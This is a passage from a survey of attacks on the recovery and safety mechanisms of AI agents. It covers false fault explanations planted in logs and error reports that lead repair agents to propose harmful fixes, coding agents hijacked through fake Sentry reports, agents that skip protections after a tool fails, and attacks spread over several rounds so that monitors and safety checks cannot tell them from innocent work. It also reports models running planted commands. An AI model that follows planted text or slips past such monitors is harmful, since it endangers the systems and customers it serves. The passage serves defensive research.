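The gate had zero losses in 576 runs, which Ma and colleagues note is what a correctly built gate should produce. It refuses any upload without a valid scan, so a single unscanned upload would have revealed a bug or a route around the gate. The result shows that the gate worked on the routes it covered, but gives little evidence of how well a company could cover every route in its own systems.

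Every sensitive action has to pass through the gate. If an agent can also send files through a command line or browser that ARGUS does not control, the duty to scan has no effect there. The duties must also be correct. A rule that omits the destination would let a scan approved for one recipient cover an upload to another. The state must not change between the final check and the action, which is hard to guarantee when the data is on several machines.

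The original design did not catch changes to the user's permissions during recovery. In tests covering files, uploads, database queries and payments, the researchers withdrew or altered the user's authorisation after the agent had begun recovering. The original version allowed all 112 actions that relied on outdated authorisation. A revised version, which checked the current authorisation before each action, rejected all 112 and still allowed legitimate recoveries. Both versions rejected forged evidence and approvals that had already been used. Because a script chose the steps in these tests, they do not show how well the system would perform against an attacker who studied it and adapted.

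ARGUS also does not prevent denial of service. If the attacker disables the scanner and no equivalent is available, the report stays where it is, which Ma and colleagues consider the correct outcome. A second scanner would let the work continue, as long as it does not share the first one's allowance, network or supplier.

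## Repair agents misled by false fault reports

The errors that led agents to skip protections were genuine, but an attacker can also plant a false explanation of an error. An agent that repairs computer systems may then apply a harmful fix.

### What an operations agent does

An *automated operations agent* looks after a computer system such as an online shop. It reads the system's *telemetry*, the records the system keeps of its own behaviour. These include logs of events, measurements such as processor load, and traces that follow a request between parts of the system.

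An alert usually starts the agent, for example when too many requests fail within a minute. The agent gathers telemetry over several rounds, settles on a cause and proposes a repair. At some companies an engineer decides whether to apply the repair, while at others an agent applies it directly. An agent that replaces software or changes security settings needs high privileges.

Outsiders can write into the logs because engineers need a record of what went wrong, and that record often includes text the outsider chose. When a login fails, the system typically records the username, and when someone requests a page that doesn't exist, it records the address. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should assume logs contain text written by adversaries. The paper is about decoys, which are fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders. A decoy that accepts files or messages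 makes the problem worse, since intruders can write whatever they like there and expect a defender to read it.

### From a false explanation to a harmful repair

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tests what an ordinary visitor to a website could do to the agent that repairs it. The attacker has no password or direct access to the logs, and doesn't know which model the agent uses or whether a person reviews its repairs.

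The attacker sends requests that fail. Each failure puts the attacker's text into the logs, and enough failures trigger the alert that starts the agent. The text describes a plausible but false cause for the failures and a matching repair. In one run, the agent blamed an outdated web server and proposed upgrading it from a software source that the attacker had named. The upgrade would not have fixed the failures, which came from the attacker's own requests, and it could have installed malicious software.

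The researchers tested two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three demonstration systems (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site). The attacker wanted the agent to add an untrusted software source, return to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. The attack succeeded in 90% of 180 trials. The success rate was lowest on the hotel site, at 82%, because the only outside text in that site's telemetry was web addresses, which garbled the attacker's message. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%), but both models were old by late 2026. Agents that ran on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert were vulnerable in 11 of 15 trials.

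A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, so the 90% measures bad proposals, not break-ins. Another language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

Three existing prompt-injection detectors missed between 85% and 100% of the planted text. The researchers also planted ordinary prompt injections, which tell an agent to abandon its task. None of these worked, and the agent recognised more than half as malicious. A false explanation instead fits the agent's task, because the agent is looking for a cause and a repair, and the log appears to contain both.

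Human review may not catch the mistake either. The agents often added correct details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, which made the false diagnosis more convincing. Comparing the logs with other measurements might not help, because the requests really had failed.

The extended version of *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* notes that an attacker could use the same route to sabotage a service or hide a real incident. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether an attacker could hide an incident from an assistant that reads security logs. They planted text in the record of an attack to make the assistant call the attack harmless, leave it out of a summary or recommend doing nothing. This worked in 26.6% of cases on average, and in 11.8% with the best of three simple defences. The study tested only GPT-4o mini, without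 tools.

### Removing outsiders' text before the agent reads it

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which replaces outsiders' text in the telemetry with neutral labels. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a unique marker through every public input it can find, then searches the telemetry for it. If the marker appears in an entry, outsiders can put text there, so AIOpsShield makes a template for that entry. It made 228 templates across the three systems.

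Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield uses the templates to find text written by outsiders and replace it with a label such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that fifty failed logins used the same username. Engineers can still read the original logs.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. They did not design new attacks against the defence. However, AIOpsShield doesn't rely on recognising hostile text, because it removes everything an outsider wrote in the entries it covers. One of Pandey and Bhujang's defences removed only suspicious phrases, and attacks still succeeded in 13.2% of cases.

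To test whether the agent could still do its job, the researchers gave it 12 tasks without an attack, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the original logs and 17 of 36 with the cleaned ones. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The agent failed five of the tasks every time with either kind of log, so those tasks could not show whether cleaning the logs made it worse. All 12 tasks came from two faults, a wrong port setting and an unregistered database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. If a shop crashed only when a customer's name contained an apostrophe, for example, the label would hide the cause.

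Cleaning untrusted text is harder for agents with broader jobs. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that stripping characters from such text reduced attacks but made agents much less useful, because ordinary tasks need the web addresses and file paths in it.

Several attackers could still get past AIOpsShield:

- Someone might find an entry that the setup missed, or one too irregular for a template to match. A language model writes many of the templates, and Pasquini and colleagues recommend checking them by hand.
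- Someone could use another route to the agent, such as the support tickets that some agents read.
- Someone could tamper with the agent's tools or software. In an incident at Amazon, an attacker put destructive instructions into an extension for the company's coding assistant, Q Developer.

An outsider can still trigger the alert, because the cleaned logs correctly show that requests failed. The agent would investigate a problem the attacker caused but would not read the attacker's explanation.

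### Tests and disclosures in 2026

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on logs and error reports stored in Amazon's cloud. Each model could propose commands, which the test software intercepted. The table shows five of the models. The middle columns give the share of 160 trials in which the model tried to run the planted command exactly as written, and the last column covers 50 trials with harmless logs.

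| Model | Planted command, agent may fix faults | Planted command, agent told only to report | Dangerous command on harmless logs, agent may fix faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the agent to only report its findings nearly eliminated the problem for every model except Llama. An agent with read-only tools would be safer still, because it could not run the command even if it didn't follow the instruction.

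Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command as written, but it tried other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the harmless trials, so the planted text still seems to have influenced it. Shah identified dangerous commands by pattern matching, which can misclassify some of them.

Filters from Microsoft and Google again did badly. Microsoft's caught 1 of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts when they appeared outside a log.

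In June 2026, Tenet Security disclosed a similar attack on coding agents, which it called "Agentjacking". The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites. A site's key for submitting reports is public, so anyone can submit a false report. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the reported errors, the agent may mistake the attacker's text for Sentry's advice and run malicious code with the developer's privileges.

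Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations. It reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests on more than 100 of them. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the agents ran the code even when told to ignore it. Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one specific piece of text. These reports would be difficult to clean the way AIOpsShield cleans logs, because the developer wants the agent to read the report's text.

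### Harmful repairs without an attacker

Llama's 44% and Claude Opus's 18% in the last column of the table count accidents, since nobody had tampered with those logs. Some of the harmless logs described incidents that engineers had already resolved, including the steps they took, which tested whether a model would repeat the old repair.

Repair agents can also make the wrong repair because they misdiagnose the fault. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes Claude as excellent at reading logs but still prone to confusing correlation with causation. For example, an agent might restart a database because it slowed down just before a crash, when something else caused both the slowdown and the crash.

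An agent can also choose the right repair but carry it out badly. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied what agents did after their own code failed partway through a series of changes. They estimate that 24.6% of these partial failures led to a harmful recovery, such as one that made the same change twice. A rule for detecting repeated calls found only 41% of the harm.

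In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) compares operations agents to the automation in control systems and expects them to cause strange accidents. After such an accident, engineers could search the original logs for the repair that the agent chose. If it appears inside a visitor's request, the cause was probably an attack.

### Reversible repairs and human approval

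A company can reduce both kinds of harm by letting agents make only low-risk repairs without approval. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tested a system that tries each repair on a simulated copy of the service first. Let *B* be the estimated disruption to other parts of the service, *B*ₘₐₓ the largest such estimate among the repairs under consideration, and *r* a score from 0 to 1 for how easily the repair can be undone. The system calculates

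*C = 1 − (B / B*ₘₐₓ*)(1 − r)*

and applies the repair automatically if *C* is at least 0.6. Suppose a repair would cause half the maximum disruption. A restart, with an *r* of 0.1, scores 0.55 and goes to a person. Restoring an earlier configuration, with an *r* of 0.9, scores 0.95 and goes ahead.

When a language model applied repairs directly, it damaged 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. The new system reduced this to 5.2% and raised the share of faults fixed within five minutes from 64% to 87.4%. But it sent 35% of repairs to people, and its average recovery time of about a minute leaves little time for anyone to read and approve a repair. Recovery would probably take longer at a real company.

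Stricter rules reduce harm, but they slow recovery and send more repairs to people. As Cai and colleagues raised the required score from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of repairs sent to people rose from 5% to 80%. Recoveries within five minutes fell from 94% to 65%.

Caution can speed up recovery, because a bad repair takes time to undo. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) set separate limits on how far a repair's effects could spread, how hard it was to reverse and how uncertain its outcome was. Repairs that failed or made things worse fell from 21.4% to 11.2%, and average recovery was 18% faster than with an unrestricted language model, even though people handled 36.5% of decisions.

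Neither study included an attacker. A reversible repair can still be insecure. For example, weakening a security setting is easy to undo and may disrupt nothing, so it could score well in Cai and colleagues' system, but someone might break in before the setting is restored. Their system limits the damage by allowing only five types of repair, none of which installs software. Dai and colleagues' system sends fewer decisions to people when the engineers on duty are busy. That makes sense during an accidental outage, but an attacker can set off many alerts to keep engineers busy, so that people review fewer decisions.

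Requiring approval for every change, as Shah recommends, doesn't have to interrupt an agent often. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the tool calls by an agent at Amazon only read data. After one alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left the decision to the engineer on duty, with the main drawback that someone had to be awake to read it.

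That engineer still relies on the agent's account of the fault, which may combine a false cause with accurate details. Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping track of where log text came from and making the model cite the log fields it relied on whenever it concludes that an event is harmless. The same rule would help with repairs, since an engineer who saw that a proposed upgrade came from the username in a failed login would have good reason to reject it.

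## How the cases compare and which defences carry over

In all seven cases, the attacker controls something the agent perceives or depends on, but usually nothing inside the agent. The cases differ in which mechanism the attack affects and who suffers the consequences.

| Case | What the attacker controls | Mechanism involved | Resulting state | Who bears the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
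| Go programs | Legal moves | Search, which should catch mistakes | Unfamiliar situation | The program's side | Real programs, including games on a public server |
| Drones and robotaxis | Satellite and radio signals, traffic cones | Failsafes and remote human help | Halted or diverted | Owners, passengers and other road users | Field tests of three drones, street incidents (many accidental), simulation |
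| Voice-controlled robots | Sound near the microphone | Stopping on a warning | Halted, or busy acknowledging warnings | Owners, and anyone whose real warning the robot ignores | Simulation |
| Endless work | Web pages or tool responses | The agent's test for finished work | Looping | The agent's owner | Mostly simulated tools, some paid sessions with real providers |
| Slow or over-strict safety checks | Text that the check reads | The check and its time limit | Halted, or acting unchecked | The owner and everyone who shares the check | Real models on test systems |
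| Skipped protections | Whether a protective tool works | Fallback after an error | Degraded | People whose data needed the protection | Real models on test systems |
| Repair agents | Text that ends up in logs and error reports | Automated repair | Recovering, then degraded | The company and its customers | Demonstration systems, controlled tests at real organisations |

Field evidence of deliberate attacks is limited. It consists mainly of cones placed on or around robotaxis, plus some malware written to make AI scanners refuse to read it.

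The owner decides how a mechanism behaves, but its failures often harm other people. When a robotaxi stops in a junction, the company loses a few fares, while an ambulance behind the car is delayed by minutes. The choice between fail-open and fail-closed also affects who is harmed. In the online shop with the slow safety check, blocking actions on timeout left some of the owner's tasks unfinished. Allowing them would, in a real shop, have risked the cardholder's money.

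### Sorting the cases by what goes wrong

In their survey of robot security, Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the first boundary the attacker crosses, such as a sensor, a memory or a network message. Their scheme helps a defender see where an attack enters. Sorting these cases by what goes wrong is more useful for choosing a defence, because one remedy may cover attacks that enter by different routes.

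Attacks on drones, robots and repair agents mostly use false triggers. The recovery mechanism works as designed, but it responds to a fake satellite signal, a fake shouted warning or a fake explanation in a log. The first defence is to check where the trigger came from.

That check achieves little when a protective tool really has failed. A signature on the error message would only prove that the scanner is down, and in 68 runs agents carried on despite valid signed evidence that a protection was missing. The designer instead has to make the upload impossible without the scan.

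An agent that keeps working on a finished task may not have encountered a fault. It keeps looping because it judges its progress from text the attacker wrote, so it needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on that text, such as a firm step limit or an outside test of the result. A step limit wouldn't help a frozen robot, because the robot is already taking no steps.

A slow safety check is a capacity problem, since the check may still give the right result. The designer should first limit how long it can take and keep one agent's requests from delaying another's. Waymo's stoppages during the power cut were also a capacity problem. The outage was real and the cars' requests were reasonable, but the remote staff could not answer them all in time.

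The Go attacks triggered no alarm and involved no false signal to check, because every move was legal and KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99%. A developer's best first step is to search for positions that the agent misjudges before an attacker finds them. This guarantees little, since newly trained adversaries beat every defended version of KataGo.

Attackers can also combine these failures. Planted text that stalls a safety check creates a bottleneck, and the resulting timeout is a real fault that the agent may handle badly. Defending against this attack requires both faster checks and a safer timeout rule.

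### When stopping is safe

Whether a machine can safely stop depends on what happens next if nobody does anything. A warehouse arm sits on a fixed base inside a marked area. Once its brakes hold, it needs neither power nor balance to stay where it is, and people can keep out of its reach. Someone who stops it a hundred times costs the warehouse output but rarely hurts anyone. (An arm that has pinned a person is an exception, because stopping may keep the pressure on.)

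Drivers approaching a car in traffic expect it to move. Where it stops depends on when the trigger arrives, and the attacker may choose that moment.

The arm and the car differ in how the harm from a needless stop compares with the harm from ignoring a true warning. Suppose 1% of warnings are true and ignoring a true one does 1,000 units of harm, so that carrying on does 10 units on average. Stopping the arm needlessly might do 1 unit of harm at any time of day, so it should stop. Stopping a car needlessly on a railway crossing might do 2,000 units. Stopping there does 1,980 units of harm on average, so the car should clear the crossing first. An attacker can wait until stopping would be that harmful before triggering a false warning.

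Most software agents are more like the arm than the car. An agent that is only reading can stop at any point, but one that stops halfway through a series of changes leaves the system inconsistent. In one of the repair studies, about a quarter of these partial failures led to a harmful recovery.

### Defences that recur

Checking a trigger's origin works best when the designer can list the legitimate sources in advance. AIOpsShield removed outsiders' text from logs, and none of the repeated attacks on the repair agent succeeded. The approach fails when anyone might have good reason to raise the alarm. For example, a visitor who sees a robot about to hurt someone has no credentials, and a traffic cone placed by a vandal looks the same as one placed by a road crew.

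Labelling unknown speakers in the robots' transcripts clearly helped only one model in four, because the language model still made the decision. Limits enforced by ordinary software did much better. External budgets stopped all 41 recorded attacks on spending, and a program that checked robots' actions against a signed mission rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. But these limits only work when someone can write the rule. A rule against passing too early protected KataGo from one attack, but nobody has written a rule for judging whether a ring of stones will survive. Attackers can also target a limit that several agents share.

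Protections hold better when designers attach them to effects rather than to steps in a procedure. ARGUS did this for uploads, file changes and database queries, and cut losses of protection from 97 to none. It can't help when the harm is a lack of progress, because a robot that stands still or an agent that repeats a harmless search produces no sensitive effect to block.

A mechanism with several graded responses can give an attacker less to gain from a false alarm. In SpecGuard, for example, false alarms left the simulated drone flying within its rules instead of forcing it to land. But an attacker may be able to push a graded system towards its most drastic response. The PX4 autopilot applies the most severe failsafe triggered, so causing a second fault can turn a return home into a landing. None of the drone studies tested how far an attacker could exploit this.

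Many of these systems eventually call a person, so designers have to keep those calls rare. In ordinary use, OpenAI's Codex stopped to ask the user after only three of 10,000 actions, but it has not been tested against an attacker who deliberately triggers these requests.

Grouping requests that share a cause might help. During a power cut, one employee could confirm the rule for dark traffic signals once for 150 cars, but a wrong answer would then affect all of them.

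### Why recorded risk should not fade

Most of these defences judge one action or one task at a time. An agent that works unattended for weeks goes through many tasks, and its safeguards usually start each one with no record of the earlier ones. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) argues that the defender loses its record of an attacker's progress even as that progress accumulates.

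The agents in this study run in rounds, working towards one goal set by a person. In each round, the agent looks for work in places such as an issue tracker, does the work, checks it, saves what it learned and decides whether to continue. The attacker can add items to those places and knows exactly how the defence works, but can't forge the defence's signatures or reach the human operator.

If a safeguard misses an attack with probability *ε* in each round, and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss in *N* rounds is

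*1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ*

A safeguard that works 95% of the time will more likely than not fail at least once in 14 rounds. Wu and colleagues qualify this figure, because a fixed rule that blocks an attack once will block the same attack every time.

Their main theorem doesn't require independence. If an attacker spreads an attack over several rounds so that everything a per-task monitor receives has the same probabilities as in innocent work, the monitor will raise the alarm equally often in both cases, however capable it is. A robot that hears identical words in a true and a false warning has the same problem. Both need further evidence to tell the cases apart, such as a record that someone rejected the same request two rounds earlier.

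The same gap exists without an attacker. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues give the example of a clinical agent that brings forward several hospital discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they break a rule about how long patients should stay under observation.

An obvious repair is to carry a risk score from round to round and let it fade. Let *rᵢ* be the risk that the system finds in round *i*, and let *Rᵢ* be the score after that round:

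*Rᵢ = max(rᵢ, γRᵢ₋₁)*

where *γ* is a number below 1. Suppose the system refuses risky tasks while the score is at least 0.5, and *γ* is 0.7. A finding of 0.8 fades to 0.56 after one quiet round and 0.39 after two, so the attacker only has to wait two rounds. The wait is the same whether the agent runs for ten rounds or ten thousand.

Wu and colleagues' system, LoopHarness, permanently sets *γ* to 1 once a rule detects a definite breach, such as a forged origin, altered memory, or a rejected task that comes back without new permission. From then on the score can rise but not fall.

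Neither a high score nor a reviewer's uncertainty is enough to lock it. An action with large consequences is not enough either, because otherwise an agent that deletes files on its owner's orders would look more suspicious every day.

The researchers compared three rules for the score, using the values above. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in each set of 200 attempts.

| Rule for the score | After 1 quiet round | After 2 quiet rounds | After 4 quiet rounds |
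|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every round | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Fade | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Lock after a breach | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### The governor and its results

LoopHarness has a *governor* that withdraws the agent's permissions in steps as the score rises, down to read-only access. The governor also counts irreversible actions that break the authorisation rules or come with evidence of an attack. When the count reaches a set limit, it halts the agent and refers the matter to the operator. LoopHarness stores the score and the count in a signed checkpoint, so tampering with the agent's memory can't lower them unnoticed. Restoring an earlier version of the memory doesn't reset them either.

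This puts a ceiling on the expected damage. Let *B* be the budget and *m* the largest number of irreversible actions possible in one round. Some unauthorised actions will satisfy the written rules even though the operator never intended them. Let *δ* be the lowest probability that a separate reviewer detects a round containing one. The expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is then at most

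*B + m − 1 + m/δ*

however long the agent runs. With a budget of 3, two actions a round and a *δ* of 0.5, the limit is 8. If *δ* is only 0.05, it rises to 44.

The part before *m/δ* depends on rules alone and holds even if the reviewing model is useless. Both parts assume, as ARGUS does, that every irreversible action passes through one gate. The value of *δ* is also assumed. Wu and colleagues tried 18 variants of an attack by someone who knew the defence. None ultimately succeeded, but the lowest rate at which the system countered an attempt was about 51%, and they say this does not measure *δ* directly.

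The main benchmark used 200 ordinary tasks and five kinds of attack, none with suspicious wording. Only 0.1% of attacks succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with between 88.4% and 97.6% against the alternatives. Agents using LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the corresponding harmless tasks, compared with 97.4% when undefended. When the same model did the work and reviewed it, completion fell to 92.9% but attack success stayed at 0.1%, which suggests that the rules provided most of the protection.

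The gap looks larger than it would in practice because the researchers designed each kind of attack to break a rule that one part of LoopHarness enforces. Most of the alternatives also could not use the relevant evidence.

A second test used tasks that had not been used in development and attacks that left some traces within a single task. A per-task safeguard alone let through 2.9% of these attacks in runs of five rounds and 6.2% in runs of 10 or 20 rounds, while LoopHarness let through none. This is better evidence of what LoopHarness adds, though the researchers used only one combination of models and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

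### An attacker who only wants to lock the system

Attackers can also exploit a score that never falls. In another test, the attacker aimed only to lock it. No run with LoopHarness completed all its tasks, while every run with only the per-task safeguard did. The lock does not expire, and LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing it. Wu and colleagues recommend, but have not built, an authenticated clearance limited to a particular kind of work.

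The 3DR Solo drone's failsafe, which only the pilot can end, has the same trade-off.

Wu and colleagues warn that a governor without a staffed escalation channel turns a safety mechanism into an availability failure. Staffing the channel would not have helped in those runs of their own test, because LoopHarness recorded no escalations. Presumably the locked score was high enough to block some tasks but too low to force a halt. A designer could fix this by having the system report a lock as soon as it sets one.

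### How to test a recovery mechanism

A test should begin with runs that contain no faults, because agents make mistakes even without them. The tester can then add random faults, followed by faults aimed at the mechanism. In the study of skipped protections, targeted faults made agents lose a protection in far more runs than random faults did.

Wu and colleagues made such comparisons more exact by pairing each attacked run in their main benchmark with a matching clean run. The two runs had the same task, instructions and tools, and differed only in the record that made one a breach. In one pair, the permission was issued before the rejection in the attacked run and after it in the clean run. A system that blocks both runs is refusing work and has not detected the attack. The defence had no access to the labels marking runs as attacked or clean, which were used only for scoring.

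Each run then needs two scores, one for the protection and one for the task.

| | Protection kept | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | The intended result | Looks like success to anyone who counts only finished tasks |
| **Task not completed** | Safe, but an attacker who wanted to stop the work has succeeded | The owner loses both |

A single success rate can be misleading, because an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect protection score and one that ignores every fault may get a perfect completion score.

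Mechanisms that respond to warnings also need tests with real emergencies. The prompt that told robots to distrust audio seemed to work until researchers tried genuine warnings, which the models almost always ignored. The lock test adds a case where the attacker gains only a stopped agent. Testers should also record what happens after the fault ends, including whether the agent resumes its work and who can restart it.

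If a mechanism never fails in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its targeted runs, so its true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. Two hundred runs without a failure would lower that limit to about 1.5%.

Even this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. The original Go adversary lost all 50 games against a retrained KataGo, which would put its win rate below about 6%. After more training, the adversary won 47% of its games.

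### What OWASP and NIST recommend

US government guidance now covers some of this. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It recommends building ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, attacking these controls in tests before relying on them, and running drills. It also recommends strengthening containment before an agent resumes work, and securing the monitors. The attacks on safety checks support this last recommendation.

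The guidance mainly covers agents that exceed their limits without being told to, and it treats actions caused by a prompt injection as a different problem. If an attacker disables the scanner and the agent then makes an upload without scanning it, neither category clearly fits, because an attacker caused the failure but nobody told the agent to skip the scan. A company with separate procedures for attacks and for misbehaving agents would have to decide which applies.

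In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and their remedies, open for comment until 18 December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses the US government's current term for AI, "super intelligence", describes a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. It also lists further work, including updated guidelines for responding to incidents. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, the companies that deploy models, and users. This is already a practical question for spending limits, which the maintainers of software for a common tool protocol left to each application.

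A list of 17 threats to agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, comes closer to the cases here. The list includes overloading agents' resources and overwhelming the people who oversee them. OWASP also describes a "reflection loop trap", in which an attacker paralyses an agent with endless self-analysis.

OWASP recommends quotas, rate limits and automatic scaling against overload. The evidence supports quotas, provided they limit tokens or spending. A rate limit on requests would miss an attack that wastes tokens in a few very long calls. Automatic scaling keeps a service running by adding capacity, but the owner then pays more, which suits an attacker who wants to run up the bill. None of the three determines what an agent does after its scanner has been disabled.

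OWASP suggests protecting human overseers by automating low-risk decisions and adjusting the amount of oversight to risk, confidence and context. Codex's figures support automating low-risk decisions. Adjusting oversight is safe only if a heavy workload can't reduce it, because an attacker can create workload.

OWASP (2025) also published a list of the top ten risks for agents. Two of them fit the repair agents well. False signals can spread through automated pipelines, and polished explanations can persuade people to approve harmful actions. OWASP says the whole list draws on experience from real deployments, though its summary includes no incident for these two.

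Newer standards move enforcement out of the model. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines points in an agent platform where developers can attach safety rules that apply while the agent runs. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which has the same initials, returns a verdict at each such point, and the program running the agent enforces it. The specification keeps no record between decisions, so on its own it would lose track of earlier risk in the way Wu and colleagues describe. But the program sends a full snapshot with every request, and could include a lasting risk score in it.

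Microsoft's system can allow an action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it. Its rules can use classifiers and model-based judges, and the system fails closed when one of these returns no usable result. Anyone able to stall such a judge could therefore block the agent's actions, as in the online-shop test.
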